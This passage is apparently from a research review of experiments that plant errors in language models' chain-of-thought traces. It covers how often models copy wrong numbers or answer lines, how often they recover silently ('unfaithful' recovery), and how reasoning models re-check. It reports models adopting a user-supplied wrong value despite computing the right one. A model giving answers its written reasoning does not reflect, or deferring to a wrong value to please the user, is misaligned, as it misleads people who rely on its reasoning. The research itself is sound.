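They also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations to predict error propagation from the kind of edit, the difficulty of the task and the combination of the two. Deviance measures how badly the model's predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, and each factor's contribution is the drop in deviance when it is added to the model. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance, the kind of edit for 0.8% and the combination for 0.4%. These shares can depend on the order in which the factors are added, and with difficulty first they were 96.7%, 2.9% and 0.4%.

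The 98.8% is a share of the deviance that the statistical model explains, not of all the variation between trials. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the three terms together explain only about a tenth of that variation.

The difficulty scale also has four levels, and multistep arithmetic is the only task at the top level. Every trial at that level had a numerical edit, so the statistical model attributes some of the 46-point difference between the two kinds of edit to difficulty. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the data are unbalanced and point out that the kind of edit has a small share in either order, but reordering can't separate two factors that always occur together. With text edits, the propagation rate on multistep arithmetic was lower than the MMLU average, which is odd for the most difficult level.

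The individual comparisons are more informative than the partition. The propagation rate was highest when the edit changed a number that the next calculation needed and that the model would have struggled to recompute. To recompute one bracket of (4 × −7 − 3) × (6 − 9 × 2), a model has to get several products and signs right, often without writing them down, whereas 3 × 12 is a single product that it has probably seen many times in training.

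### Why GSM8K gives such different results

Jia and Mu's propagation rate of 3.9% on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with the large losses that Aravindan and Kejriwal found on the same dataset. The two studies can be compared directly on Llama 3.1 8B. Jia and Mu found that 12.4% of the model's edited traces led to wrong answers, while Aravindan and Kejriwal found that a wrong sum reduced its accuracy from 96% to 61%.

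One difference is what the edits changed. Jia and Mu made 2,189 edits to Gemma's GSM8K traces, and 1,714 of them swapped an operator. If 3 × 12 = 36 becomes 3 + 12 = 36, the line is false but still contains the right value, so a model that copies 36 gets the right answer. The trial then counts as bypassing the written reasoning, even though the model used the written value. Jia and Mu describe the edit only as a change of operator, so it is unclear how often the old result stayed in place.

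The remaining 475 edits changed a number, and 8.6% of them led to wrong answers. In the printed example, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" becomes "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". The 3 comes from the question, so the model can copy it from there again. Aravindan and Kejriwal instead falsified computed results, which a model usually can't copy from the question and may have to recalculate.

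The difficulty of that calculation can't explain the gap between the two studies, because both used grade-school arithmetic. The choice of problems may explain part of it. Jia and Mu kept only problems that each model had solved, which removed few for Gemma but nearly half for Llama. Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't filter problems this way, and they didn't use the model's own opening steps.

These differences occur together, so the two studies can't show how much each one matters. In an earlier experiment, Yee and colleagues varied the kind of number within a single model.

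### Copied numbers, computed numbers and repeated errors

In 2024, Yee and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on GSM8K and three other collections of word problems. For each model and collection, they sampled 300 problems the model had solved correctly, changed a number in the trace, usually by 1 to 3, and let the model continue. They read and classified every recovery by hand.

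For GPT-4 they compared three types of error. As in the first section, copying errors affect numbers that the text has already stated correctly, and calculation errors affect numbers that the trace has just computed. The third type, a propagated calculation error, changes a computed number both the first and second time it appears. In one example, Carmen has 100 dollars and Samantha has 25 more. The trace gives Samantha 123 dollars instead of 125, then uses 123 again to work out what a third girl has.

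| Collection | Recovery from a copying error | Recovery from a calculation error | Recovery from a propagated calculation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99% | 78% | 33% |
| ASDiv | 97% | 74% | 53% |
| SVAMP | 98% | 77% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79% | 26% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4 failed to recover from 5% of copying errors and 21% of calculation errors. The 5% is close to the rate Jia and Mu found with Gemma, which supports the idea that their rate was low largely because the model could correct the errors by rereading the question. GPT-4 still recovered from most calculation errors, which it could not correct by copying the right value from the text.

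The failure rate for propagated errors on GSM8K was 74%. Yee and colleagues' explanation is that a value that appears twice seems better supported than one that appears once. Where they cut the trace may also have mattered. They cut it directly after the second wrong number, which can fall in the middle of the next calculation, as it does for Samantha's 123. The model then has to finish a sentence that already contains the wrong operand, whereas after a single calculation error it can start a new sentence and redo the sum.

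### Larger errors and a reason to expect them

To test whether models recover more often from conspicuous errors, Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to the correct value. The recoveries they call "faithful" include those in which the model explicitly comments on the error, redoes the calculation in writing or states the right value straight away. In "unfaithful" recoveries, the text doesn't show how the model got back to the right value. Unfaithful recovery corresponds fairly closely to silent recovery, but faithful recovery is broader than explicit correction. The results on GSM8K were as follows.

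| Model | All recoveries, +1 | All recoveries, +101 | Faithful, +1 | Faithful, +101 | Unfaithful, +1 | Unfaithful, +101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 98% | 51% | 81% | 28% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 90% | 3% | 2% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 79% | 3% | 7% | 29% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. When the error was 1, Llama 3 70B recovered in only about a third of cases, so a model much larger than Gemma-2-9B can also follow planted errors on GSM8K most of the time.

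Jia and Mu also varied the size of the error and found almost no effect. They added 1, doubled the number, or doubled it and added 3, and the propagation rate stayed between 5.9% and 8.6% on GSM8K and between 64.5% and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. Doubling a small number still gives a plausible one, whereas adding 101 to the price of a yogurt gives an absurd one. On GSM8K, Gemma already recovered more than nine times in ten, so it had little room to improve. On multistep arithmetic, noticing a wrong number would help only if the model could then work out the right one.

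Yee and colleagues gave the models a reason to expect mistakes in two ways. In one condition they replaced ten characters in the text before the error, leaving the numbers unchanged, so that the trace looked careless. This raised recovery on GSM8K from 79% to 83% for GPT-4, from 70% to 99% for Claude 3 Opus and from 42% to 52% for Llama 3 70B. In the other condition they replaced the usual opening, "Let's think step by step", with a version that also reminded the model to notice and fix mistakes. This had less effect on total recovery. On GSM8K it raised recovery by 7 points for Claude 3 Opus and barely changed it for the other two.

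The reminder did affect how the models recovered. On GSM8K, faithful recoveries rose from 52% to 65% for GPT-4, from 3% to 16% for Claude 3 Opus and from 1% to 4% for Llama 3 70B, while unfaithful ones fell in all three. With the careless-looking text, GPT-4's faithful recoveries also rose and its unfaithful ones fell, but Claude's unfaithful recoveries rose from 66% to 97% and its faithful ones stayed near zero.

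Yee and colleagues concluded that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery because the two responded differently, and wrote that factors which increased one decreased the other. Their figures are more mixed, since a larger error raised both kinds for Llama 3 70B and moved GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in opposite directions. Both rates are also shares of the same set of responses, so when nearly every response is a recovery, one rate can rise much only if the other falls. A single process that finds the right value, followed by a separate tendency to mention the error or not, would produce much the same pattern.

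Models may also follow a wrong value that they have noticed, if they think the user wants them to. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives one GSM8K-style example in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, which is 498. The researchers added to the question that Alex's recorded weight was 497. In ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 used 497 nine times, Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. All three models noticed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually treated the recorded weight as an instruction that overrode the calculation. The wrong value was in the question, not in the trace, and one problem can't support a general rate. Still, the example shows that a model can follow a wrong value even when it has computed the right one.

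### Early and late errors

An error near the start of a trace leaves more steps that can go wrong, but also more text in which the model can recover. Jia and Mu found that the propagation rate fell from 33.5% for edits a quarter of the way through the trace to 27.4% halfway and 22.5% at three quarters. Part of this fall comes from having fewer steps left. The rate was 19.7% with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more.

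When Jia and Mu compared only traces with three or four steps left, the propagation rates at the three positions were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so the steady fall disappeared. The late edits in this group include many hard BBH questions, whose rate there was 38.1%, compared with 4.8% for GSM8K. Jia and Mu conclude that position and remaining steps both matter, but less than difficulty.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report the opposite trend. They planted errors in correct GSM8K traces by Qwen2.5-7B, slightly changing a number or replacing an operator with its inverse, and had the model resume from there. In four-step solutions, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points at step 2, 29.6 points at step 3 and 51.7 points at step 4. They call this late-stage fragility and attribute it to the model becoming committed to its line of reasoning. Their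 correction method, ASCoT, checks late steps more strictly.

Their largest losses come from errors in the last step, while Jia and Mu placed their latest edits three quarters of the way through the trace, usually with at least one step to go. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of operator errors, an error in step 2 caused a loss of 17.9 points when the solution had three steps but 44.0 points when step 2 was the last. The error was in the same position both times, so being in the final step seems to matter more than coming late.

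That doesn't remove the whole disagreement. In the four-step solutions, the loss doubled between steps 2 and 3, neither of which is the last step. Jia and Mu's figures go the other way, but they pool three collections, and GSM8K contributes only about a tenth of the continuations. Zhang and colleagues' results are also inconsistent. For what appears to be the same experiment, their appendix gives losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, which is almost no trend. The two studies therefore disagree about how position matters in the middle of a trace. The evidence for late-stage fragility is strongest for the last step, where the model has no calculation left to do and a wrong answer may only mean that it repeated the number in front of it.

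## Where the final answer comes from when the last written number is wrong

Researchers can test the readout by itself by giving the model a finished trace in which only the last number is wrong. For the pens problem, the trace would read 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27, 27 × 2 = 70, and the model would only have to give the answer. If it answers 70, it copied the last number. If it answers 54, it used something else, such as the written 27, the question, or a product it computed internally while reading the trace.

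### Replacing the last number, then removing it

Liu ran this test on three small models trained to follow instructions: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They solved 67%, 46% and 66% of the first 500 GSM8K test problems, respectively, and Liu kept the problems that each model had solved. Liu prefilled a trace, added the four hash signs that come before the final answer in GSM8K solutions, and let the model write at most 32 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for written work.

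The table shows how each version of the trace would look for the pens problem and how often each model gave the right answer. The conditions use slightly different subsets of problems.

| Version of the trace | Pens example | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27, 27 × 2 = 54 | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong steps, right answer | 4 × 15 = 46, 46 − 11 = 35, 35 × 3 = 54 | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
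| Every number wrong | 4 × 15 = 46, 46 − 11 = 35, 35 × 3 = 70 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27, 27 × 2 = 70 | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Answer removed | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27 | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Answer removed, closing sentence added | The same, then a sentence without numbers | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| No trace | – | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

When the written steps were wrong but the written answer, 54, was right, Qwen and Llama gave 54 almost every time, although the steps no longer led to it. When the steps were right but the written answer was wrong, Qwen repeated the wrong answer in 92.4% of cases and gave the right one in only 7.6%. Llama repeated the wrong answer in 91.1% of cases and Gemma in 57.4%.

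That doesn't show that copying displaced a calculation, because models this small may be unable to do the last step without writing it down. So Liu cut each trace before the first appearance of the right answer, which left about 79% of the text. Qwen's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 39.9%. Without a trace it was only 10.6%, so Qwen was not simply solving the problem again from the question. Accuracy stayed high (46.1%) when Liu closed the shortened trace with a sentence that contained no number, so the abrupt ending doesn't explain the rise either.

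Given the same steps, Qwen therefore reached the right answer about 32 percentage points more often when there was no wrong number to copy. On roughly a third of the problems, it could have worked out the answer but copied instead. Liu describes this as copying taking precedence over computation, but leaves open whether copying suppresses the calculation or the model never starts it.

On most of the other problems, there was no successful calculation for the wrong number to displace. In 237 of the 308 shortened traces, a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer, yet Qwen got only 45% of these right. It got 23% of the others right. Removing the wrong number raised accuracy by 10 points for Llama and 5 for Gemma, so the evidence for precedence is strong mainly for Qwen. These figures may also understate what the models can do, because a shortened trace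 still ends in a number, such as 27, that they can copy instead of calculating the answer.

Liu also describes the wrong-answer condition inconsistently. Liu first defines a condition with wrong steps and the right answer, then says the wrong-answer traces were built from that condition, but calls its steps correct. If the steps were altered, it is unsurprising that accuracy was as low as with every number wrong. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the right answer in the trace and adding a wrong number after it.

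### How the wrong number is presented

In one example from this second experiment, the trace reaches the correct answer, 72, but Liu inserted "Therefore, the answer is 45" before the hash signs. Qwen answered 45. When the inserted number differed from the correct answer by one, Qwen and Llama both repeated it in 95% of cases. When it was a random number with the same number of digits, Qwen repeated it in 88% of cases and Llama in 87%.

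The wording around the number made a large difference:

| Text added after the right answer (with 45 as the wrong number) | Qwen repeats it | Llama repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is 45" | 89% | 88% |
| "But wait, actually it should be 45" | 77% | 85% |
| 45 on its own | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: 45" | 21% | 34% |

When the wrong number stood on its own and the models didn't repeat it, they usually gave the right answer. They therefore repeat the last number that the text presents as the answer, not just whatever number comes last. The second wording also makes it less clear that repeating the number is a fault, because any reader would take "actually it should be 45" as a correction.

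The position of the step containing the right answer also matters. Liu shuffled the steps and put that one at different places in the trace. Qwen was right in 61% to 69% of cases when it came anywhere before the end and in 99% when it came last. For Llama the figures were 62% to 77% and 96%.

The two models differed when the added number was an intermediate result from the trace, like the 27 in the pens problem. Qwen repeated it in 86% of cases, while Llama repeated it in only 25% and gave the right answer in almost all the others. Llama seems less likely to repeat a number that already has another role in the solution.

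### Gemma's weaker copying

Gemma's results are harder to interpret because it often failed to give the right answer even after an unaltered trace. Liu reports its accuracy on unaltered traces as 60% in one table and 99.7% in another. The added-number experiment used only the 196 problems on which Gemma responded properly, and it repeated the wrong number in just 12% to 19% of cases.

This seems inconsistent with the 57% rate in the earlier test, where Liu replaced the right answer instead of adding a wrong one after it. Gemma may reject a wrong answer mainly when the text contains a better one. In the earlier test the right answer appeared nowhere, so Gemma would have had to calculate it, and its 5.8% accuracy on the shortened traces suggests it rarely could. If so, Gemma still copies but is better at choosing which number to copy.

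### Switching off attention heads

If the answer comes from a written number, some attention heads must carry that number to the position where the model answers. Liu ranked the heads by how much weight they put on the right answer in the trace, then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero.

Switching off five heads in Llama lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads had no effect. In 14 of the 21 failures, Llama answered with two or three times the right number. Liu takes this as a sign that the model could no longer copy and instead calculated the answer incorrectly. In Qwen, switching off the top five heads had no effect. Accuracy was 86% with 14 heads off, 68% with 15 and 22% with 20, so Qwen seems to rely on many heads. In Gemma, a single head accounted for a 19-point loss in accuracy.

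Setting a head's output to zero gives the rest of the network an input it never normally receives, which can cause damage unrelated to copying. Liu therefore repeated the test with each head's average output in place of zero. The loss from Gemma's single head shrank to half a point, and Llama's loss never exceeded 6.5 points. Replacing 20 heads still produced losses of 52 points for Gemma and 34 for Qwen. The evidence that heads carry the answer from the trace is reasonably good for these groups of 20, but weak for any particular head.

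### Why altering the end of a trace can mislead

Many studies alter different parts of a finished trace to find out which steps the answer depends on. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that these tests often show only where the answer is written. The example solutions in GSM8K end with a line such as "The answer is 54", so altering the end of the trace changes that line as well as the last calculations.

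Garcia divided such solutions into thirds and changed every eligible step in one third by swapping operations, adding one to numbers and switching words such as "plus" and "minus". Garcia then repeated the test after replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B.

| Part altered | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
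| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line in place, only the last steps appear to matter. Altering the last third lowered the score by 76 points, and altering the rest did not lower it. Without the line, altering the last third lowered the score by only 4 points, and altering the middle third had the largest effect, at 6 points.

The factor of 19 is rough. The accuracies with the answer line seem to come from 100 problems and those without it from 300, although Garcia describes the two sets as matched. The neutral sentence also contains no number, so there was less to alter in the last third. With Qwen 2.5-7B, removing the answer line alone cut accuracy from 61% to 27%, which makes the full comparison hard to interpret. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems that this model solved in both formats. On those problems, altering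 the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 without it, a ninefold reduction.

The pattern reverses when a trace never restates the answer, and altering the beginning then lowers accuracy more than altering the end. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose traces give the key quantities at the start and have no answer line at the end. For Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, altering the first third of these traces cut accuracy from 80% to 3%, while altering the last third cut it to 70%.

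#### Garcia's three controls

Garcia proposes three checks for studies of this kind:

1. **Ask the question without a trace.** If the model can solve the problem this way, a steady answer after an alteration doesn't show that it ignored the steps, because it may never have needed them. Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of the GSM8K problems without a trace, but on an easier set that Garcia tried first, models solved many of them.
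2. **Record where the trace gives the final answer.** If every trace ends with the answer, a loss from altering the end may come from the missing answer and not from the damaged calculation. Garcia recommends repeating the test without the answer line to see whether the most sensitive part moves.
3. **Alter the beginning, middle and end separately.** A study that alters only the end of a GSM8K trace will find a large loss and has nothing to compare it with.

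Garcia presents the GSM8K experiment as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' test and concludes that this kind of protocol gives misleading results. But in Lanham and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the model regenerated everything after the planted mistake, so it had no original answer line to copy. Garcia's second control is essential for tests that leave a finished trace in place and much less important for tests that cut the trace at the error, while the first control matters for both.

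### Right steps against a wrong answer line

Garcia also combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems for each combination. Qwen 2.5-3B responded as follows.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100% correct | 40% correct, 56% followed the wrong line |
| Wrong steps | 95% correct | 2% correct, 95% followed the wrong line |

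The answer line had a larger effect than the steps, since a correct line almost entirely made up for wrong steps. But the steps still had an influence, because correct steps lowered the share of final answers that followed a wrong line from 95% to 56% in one model and from 92% to 65% in Qwen3-8B.

As in Liu's experiments, a wrong answer had the most influence when it came last. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it was the last line of the trace, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a heading before the question. The effect also occurred when the answers were words. On 150 commonsense questions of this kind, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line in 76% of cases.

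Instruction training doesn't seem to cause the copying either. Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the wrong line in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the trained version. Liu also found copying in the small models before instruction training.

Garcia's design gives weaker evidence about computation than Liu's shortened traces. In GSM8K solutions, the last calculation usually gives the answer before the answer line repeats it. Removing only the answer line can therefore leave the right number in the text, and a model that still answers correctly may have copied it. Garcia's tests with a wrong answer line mostly show which of two written numbers the model uses.

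### How model size changes copying

Garcia gave models with 3 to 32 billion parameters correct steps followed by a wrong answer line:

| Model | Parameters | Followed the wrong line | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 3 billion | 63% | 500 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 billion | 47% | 200 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 8 billion | 100% | 200 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 100 |
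| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 73% | 100 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 30% | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 48% | 200 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 33 billion | 1% | 100 |

Among the models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all but Phi-3-mini followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-3-mini solved only 33% of the problems even with a correct answer line, so its lower rate is weak evidence that it resists wrong ones. The larger models followed the wrong line less often, and Qwen 2.5-32B almost never did.

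Garcia's 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from scoring that ignored the sign of the answer. The model often added a minus sign, writing −260 for 260, and counting only exact matches gives 30%. The model never gave the right answer, so the wrong line clearly had an effect. However, that test used a more forceful version of the line. With the same problems and wording for each size, the rate in the Qwen 2.5 family was 59% at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B, which is a fairer measure of the trend than a fall from 100%.

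Qwen 2.5-32B could solve 30% of the problems without a trace, so it might have resisted the wrong lines by going back to the question. Garcia checked the 70 problems it couldn't solve without a trace, and it followed the wrong line on only one. It must have been using the steps, though it may have read the answer from the last step.

Liu found the change at a smaller model size. When Liu added a wrong answer after the right one, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in 9.5% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 5% to 32%, depending on the kind of wrong number. Their smaller counterparts had repeated it in 87% to 95% of cases. The larger models still relied heavily on the right answer being in the trace, but less completely. When the steps were wrong but the final number was right, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was about 20 points lower than with an unaltered trace, while the 1B version lost close to nothing.

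Qwen 2.5-7B had a follow rate of 9.5% in Liu's test and at least 59% in Garcia's. Liu left in the step that gives the right answer and added a competing statement to the trace, while Garcia replaced the original answer line, so only the wrong number was presented as the answer. The prompts also differed in wording and format, and neither study varied these factors one at a time. Gemma's results in Liu's two tests suggest that whether a right answer remains matters a great deal. A follow rate for a 7B model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other numbers the model could have copied.

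The trend with size is clear within each study, but larger models are also trained differently, and the two 14B Qwen models had rates of 6% and 48% in tests with different wording.

### Reasoning models and one altered digit

Models trained to reason at length might check a wrong result before repeating it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested five such models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao. The problems were sums of a 15-digit and a 13-digit number, products of an 8-digit and a 7-digit number, and six word problems with large numbers. The researchers first made sure that each model could solve the problems by itself.

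They took DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and changed one or more digits in the results at the ends of its calculations. They then gave a model the question again, along with the altered reasoning and a phrase presenting it as the model's previous thought. Unlike Liu's models, these models had a new turn and plenty of room to redo the calculation. Four of the five were also given reasoning that another model had written.

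In one case, the researchers changed the product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991 from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote out all the partial products correctly and began to add them. In its last line, it added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180 but wrote the altered product instead of the correct one. In an addition problem, Doubao worked out every digit of the total correctly, column by column, but gave the altered total when it combined the digits.

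To measure this, Cui and colleagues used the score

r = D_T / (2 · D_T − D_CPT),

where D_T is the number of altered digits and D_CPT is the number of those digits that appear in the model's answer. With one altered digit, r is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if it doesn't. A score of 0.5 therefore means full resistance, not adoption in half the cases. They averaged r over the problems, and doubling the average and subtracting 1 gives the share of problems on which the model adopted the digit. The table shows this share for the word problems.

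| Model | No warning | Told that errors are possible | Told that there are errors | Also made to start again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | about 67% | about 67% | 0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Doubao | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| o1 | about 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

These shares come from at most six problems per model, so one answer can account for a difference of 33 points. The researchers kept the set small because they had to read the reasoning by hand. The increase for o3-mini after a warning is probably noise.

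In the last column, Cui and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply so that the model would reconsider the problem from the start. This was also the most effective method on the long sums and products, but it sometimes led DeepSeek-R1 to make new mistakes. In one reply, the model left out the last partial product and gave 159,973,350,017,180, which is wrong but does not follow the altered digits. The milder warnings generally reduced adoption on these tasks, although they made o1 do worse.

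The models were also more likely to notice an alteration when it changed more digits. Cui and colleagues think the size of the difference may be what matters, which fits Yee and colleagues' finding that models recover more often from an error of 101 than from an error of 1. In one word problem, a model noticed that its total differed from the earlier one by 3,000 dollars and kept its own total.

Changing the rest of the reasoning also helped. On the sums, the models adopted the altered result less often when the researchers deleted DeepSeek-R1's reflection on its work, deleted its verification of the result, or inserted unrelated reasoning about angles. Deleting the reflection helped most. The researchers conclude that the result at the end of a calculation matters more than the structure around it. Another possibility is that a reflection which appears to confirm the wrong result makes it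 more convincing, so the model is less likely to check it.

The models also reasoned for less time when they were given an earlier result, in some cases over 60% less than when they first solved the problem. On the word problems, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for less time and adopted the altered digit, while o3-mini reasoned for longer and did not. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models accept the earlier result after only a brief check. Two models are too few to show that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to adopt an altered digit.

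### Reading a finished trace and writing one

In all these experiments, the model received a trace and had to give an answer, so they show only how a model reads a finished trace. A model could do a real calculation to write the last line and then copy the answer from it. Liu makes no claim about how models produce the steps.

Liu also found this pattern when models wrote freely. Their answers matched the last number in their own traces 96% to 97% of the time, and 90% to 96% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is compatible with copying, but a model that recomputed the last step and made the same mistake would also give a matching answer, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Liu changed the number.

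Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, then cut each solution off after every step and asked the model for the answer immediately. The model was right in 1.5% of cases before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three. With the whole solution, it was right in 56%. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could already answer 3.5% after the first step, compared with 4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B.

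So these models had not settled on the answer before they started writing, and the steps helped them reach it. Yet when Garcia took 147 correct solutions that Qwen 2.5-3B had written and put a wrong answer line at the end, the model followed that line instead of the steps in 69% of cases. Garcia's cuts don't show how each step used the one before, because accuracy would rise just as gradually in a model that multiplied 3 × 12 again before subtracting 9 as in one that copied the 36.

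## Planted errors in models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long trace between two special markers, then a shorter response that contains the answer. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to write the kinds of trace that lead to a correct answer. If the reward depends only on that answer, a trace in which the model makes a mistake and later corrects it gets the same reward as a flawless one. Models trained this way often write "wait" or "let me check", go back to the question and start again.

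Training models to reason at length adds a third behaviour, re-checking, to copying and silent recomputation. A model given the planted error 3 × 12 = 38 might write 38 − 9 = 29 and 29 × 2 = 58, then return to the first line, correct it to 36 and finish with 54. An experimenter would count this trial as copying if they scored the next step, but as a recovery if they scored the final answer.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) give several examples of this kind in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. In one, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres 3 times a week, but the planted text has 4 times a week. QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, first calculated 12 sprints and 720 metres. It then wrote that the figure in the problem is 3 times a week, and ended with the correct answer of 540 metres.

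### An error in the first hundred tokens

Silver and his co-authors tested seven models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then made one change to this opening that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and the tested model continued from the altered text as if the text were its own. In a second condition, Llama 3.1 405B also wrote the opening, so all seven models continued from the same text.

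The table gives each model's accuracy after the planted error as a share of its accuracy without the error. The reasoning models are QwQ and R1.

| Model | GSM8K, own opening | GSM8K, other opening | MATH-500, own opening | MATH-500, other opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 12% | 10% | 31% | 35% |
| Nemo 12B | 11% | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13% | 18% | 44% | 48% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 70% | 25% | 72% | 59% |
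| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 48% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44% | 41% | 63% | 63% |
| R1 (671B) | 93% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

R1 lost very little in any condition, but it is by far the largest of the seven models, so its lead can't be attributed to its training alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which were not trained to reason at length, did almost as well as QwQ on MATH-500 when they continued their own openings. Silver and his co-authors conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability that large models already have.

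A model could fix most of the errors by re-reading the question. Of the 15 examples in the paper, 14 change something stated in the question, such as the number of servings in a carton. Yee and colleagues would call these copying errors. The exception is a planted minus sign in "125 pounds − 498 pounds", after which Gemma 2 27B wrote "= 623 pounds", the correct sum, without comment. R1's recovery rate is therefore good evidence that it re-reads the question, but weaker evidence that it would redo a calculation.

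Even so, the smaller models did surprisingly badly. Gemma 2 27B kept only 13% of its accuracy on GSM8K, whereas Jia and Mu found that the smaller Gemma-2-9B went wrong after 3.9% of their edits to the same kind of problem. Part of the gap probably comes from how the errors were written. Jia and Mu mostly swapped an operator, which may have left the correct result unchanged. Llama 3.1 405B was told to make an error that would matter, and the example it was given carried the error through, changing "60% of $5", which gives $3, to "60% more than $5", which gives $8.

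#### How late the correction comes

The printed examples differ a lot in when the model reacts to the error. In one opening, a robe needs twice as much white fibre as blue, when it needs half as much in the question. R1 finished the given sentence and immediately went back to the question. In another problem, Lloyd earns 10 dollars an hour, but the altered opening changes this to 12. Qwen 2.5 72B used 12 for both weeks and got a total of 156 dollars before it pointed out the discrepancy and recalculated the total as 130.

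Llama 3.3 70B corrected one planted error because a result looked impossible. The opening gave a building 6 units per floor instead of 8, and the model carried this through to 67.5 occupied units. It wrote that there can't be half a unit, went back to the question and corrected the figure to 8. If the planted number had led to a whole number of units, the model would not have had this reason to recheck.

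A model can correct a planted error and still give the wrong final answer. In a pension problem, Llama 3.3 70B immediately replaced a planted 10% with the correct 5% and calculated the correct answer, $25,000. It then tried other interpretations of the question and gave $37,500 as its final answer. Scoring only the final answer would count this trial as a failure, even though the model had corrected the planted error.

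#### Openings in another model's style

QwQ kept 70% of its accuracy on GSM8K when it had written the opening itself and 25% when Llama 3.1 405B had written it. After reading the continuations, Silver and his co-authors concluded that QwQ starts checking itself only if the opening resembles its usual style. In one failure, Llama's opening gave a download speed of 5 gigabytes per minute instead of 2. QwQ wrote a brief, conventional solution using 5 throughout, without checking it, and answered 76 minutes instead of 160.

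The experiment has no run in which the models continue an unaltered opening, so we can't tell how much of QwQ's loss comes from the error and how much from the unfamiliar style. Silver and his co-authors also ran the models through commercial services and could not be sure that every service treated the opening as the model's own unfinished turn.

### Wrong steps throughout the trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, placed errors much later as well. They took traces from nine open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition maths problems that all the models could solve. They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and either added a wrong step or replaced the last step with a false mathematical statement. Each model then continued its own trace eight times, and a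 problem counted as solved if at least five of the eight answers were right.

The models recovered in nearly all cases. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs), was the weakest. Errors near the start did more harm than later ones, which agrees with Jia and Mu's figures but not with the late-stage fragility that Zhang and colleagues report. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

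However, some of the planted steps may not have been wrong. In the printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The "wrong" step sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the problem. The false statement in the same table really is false, and the model rejected it in its next sentence.

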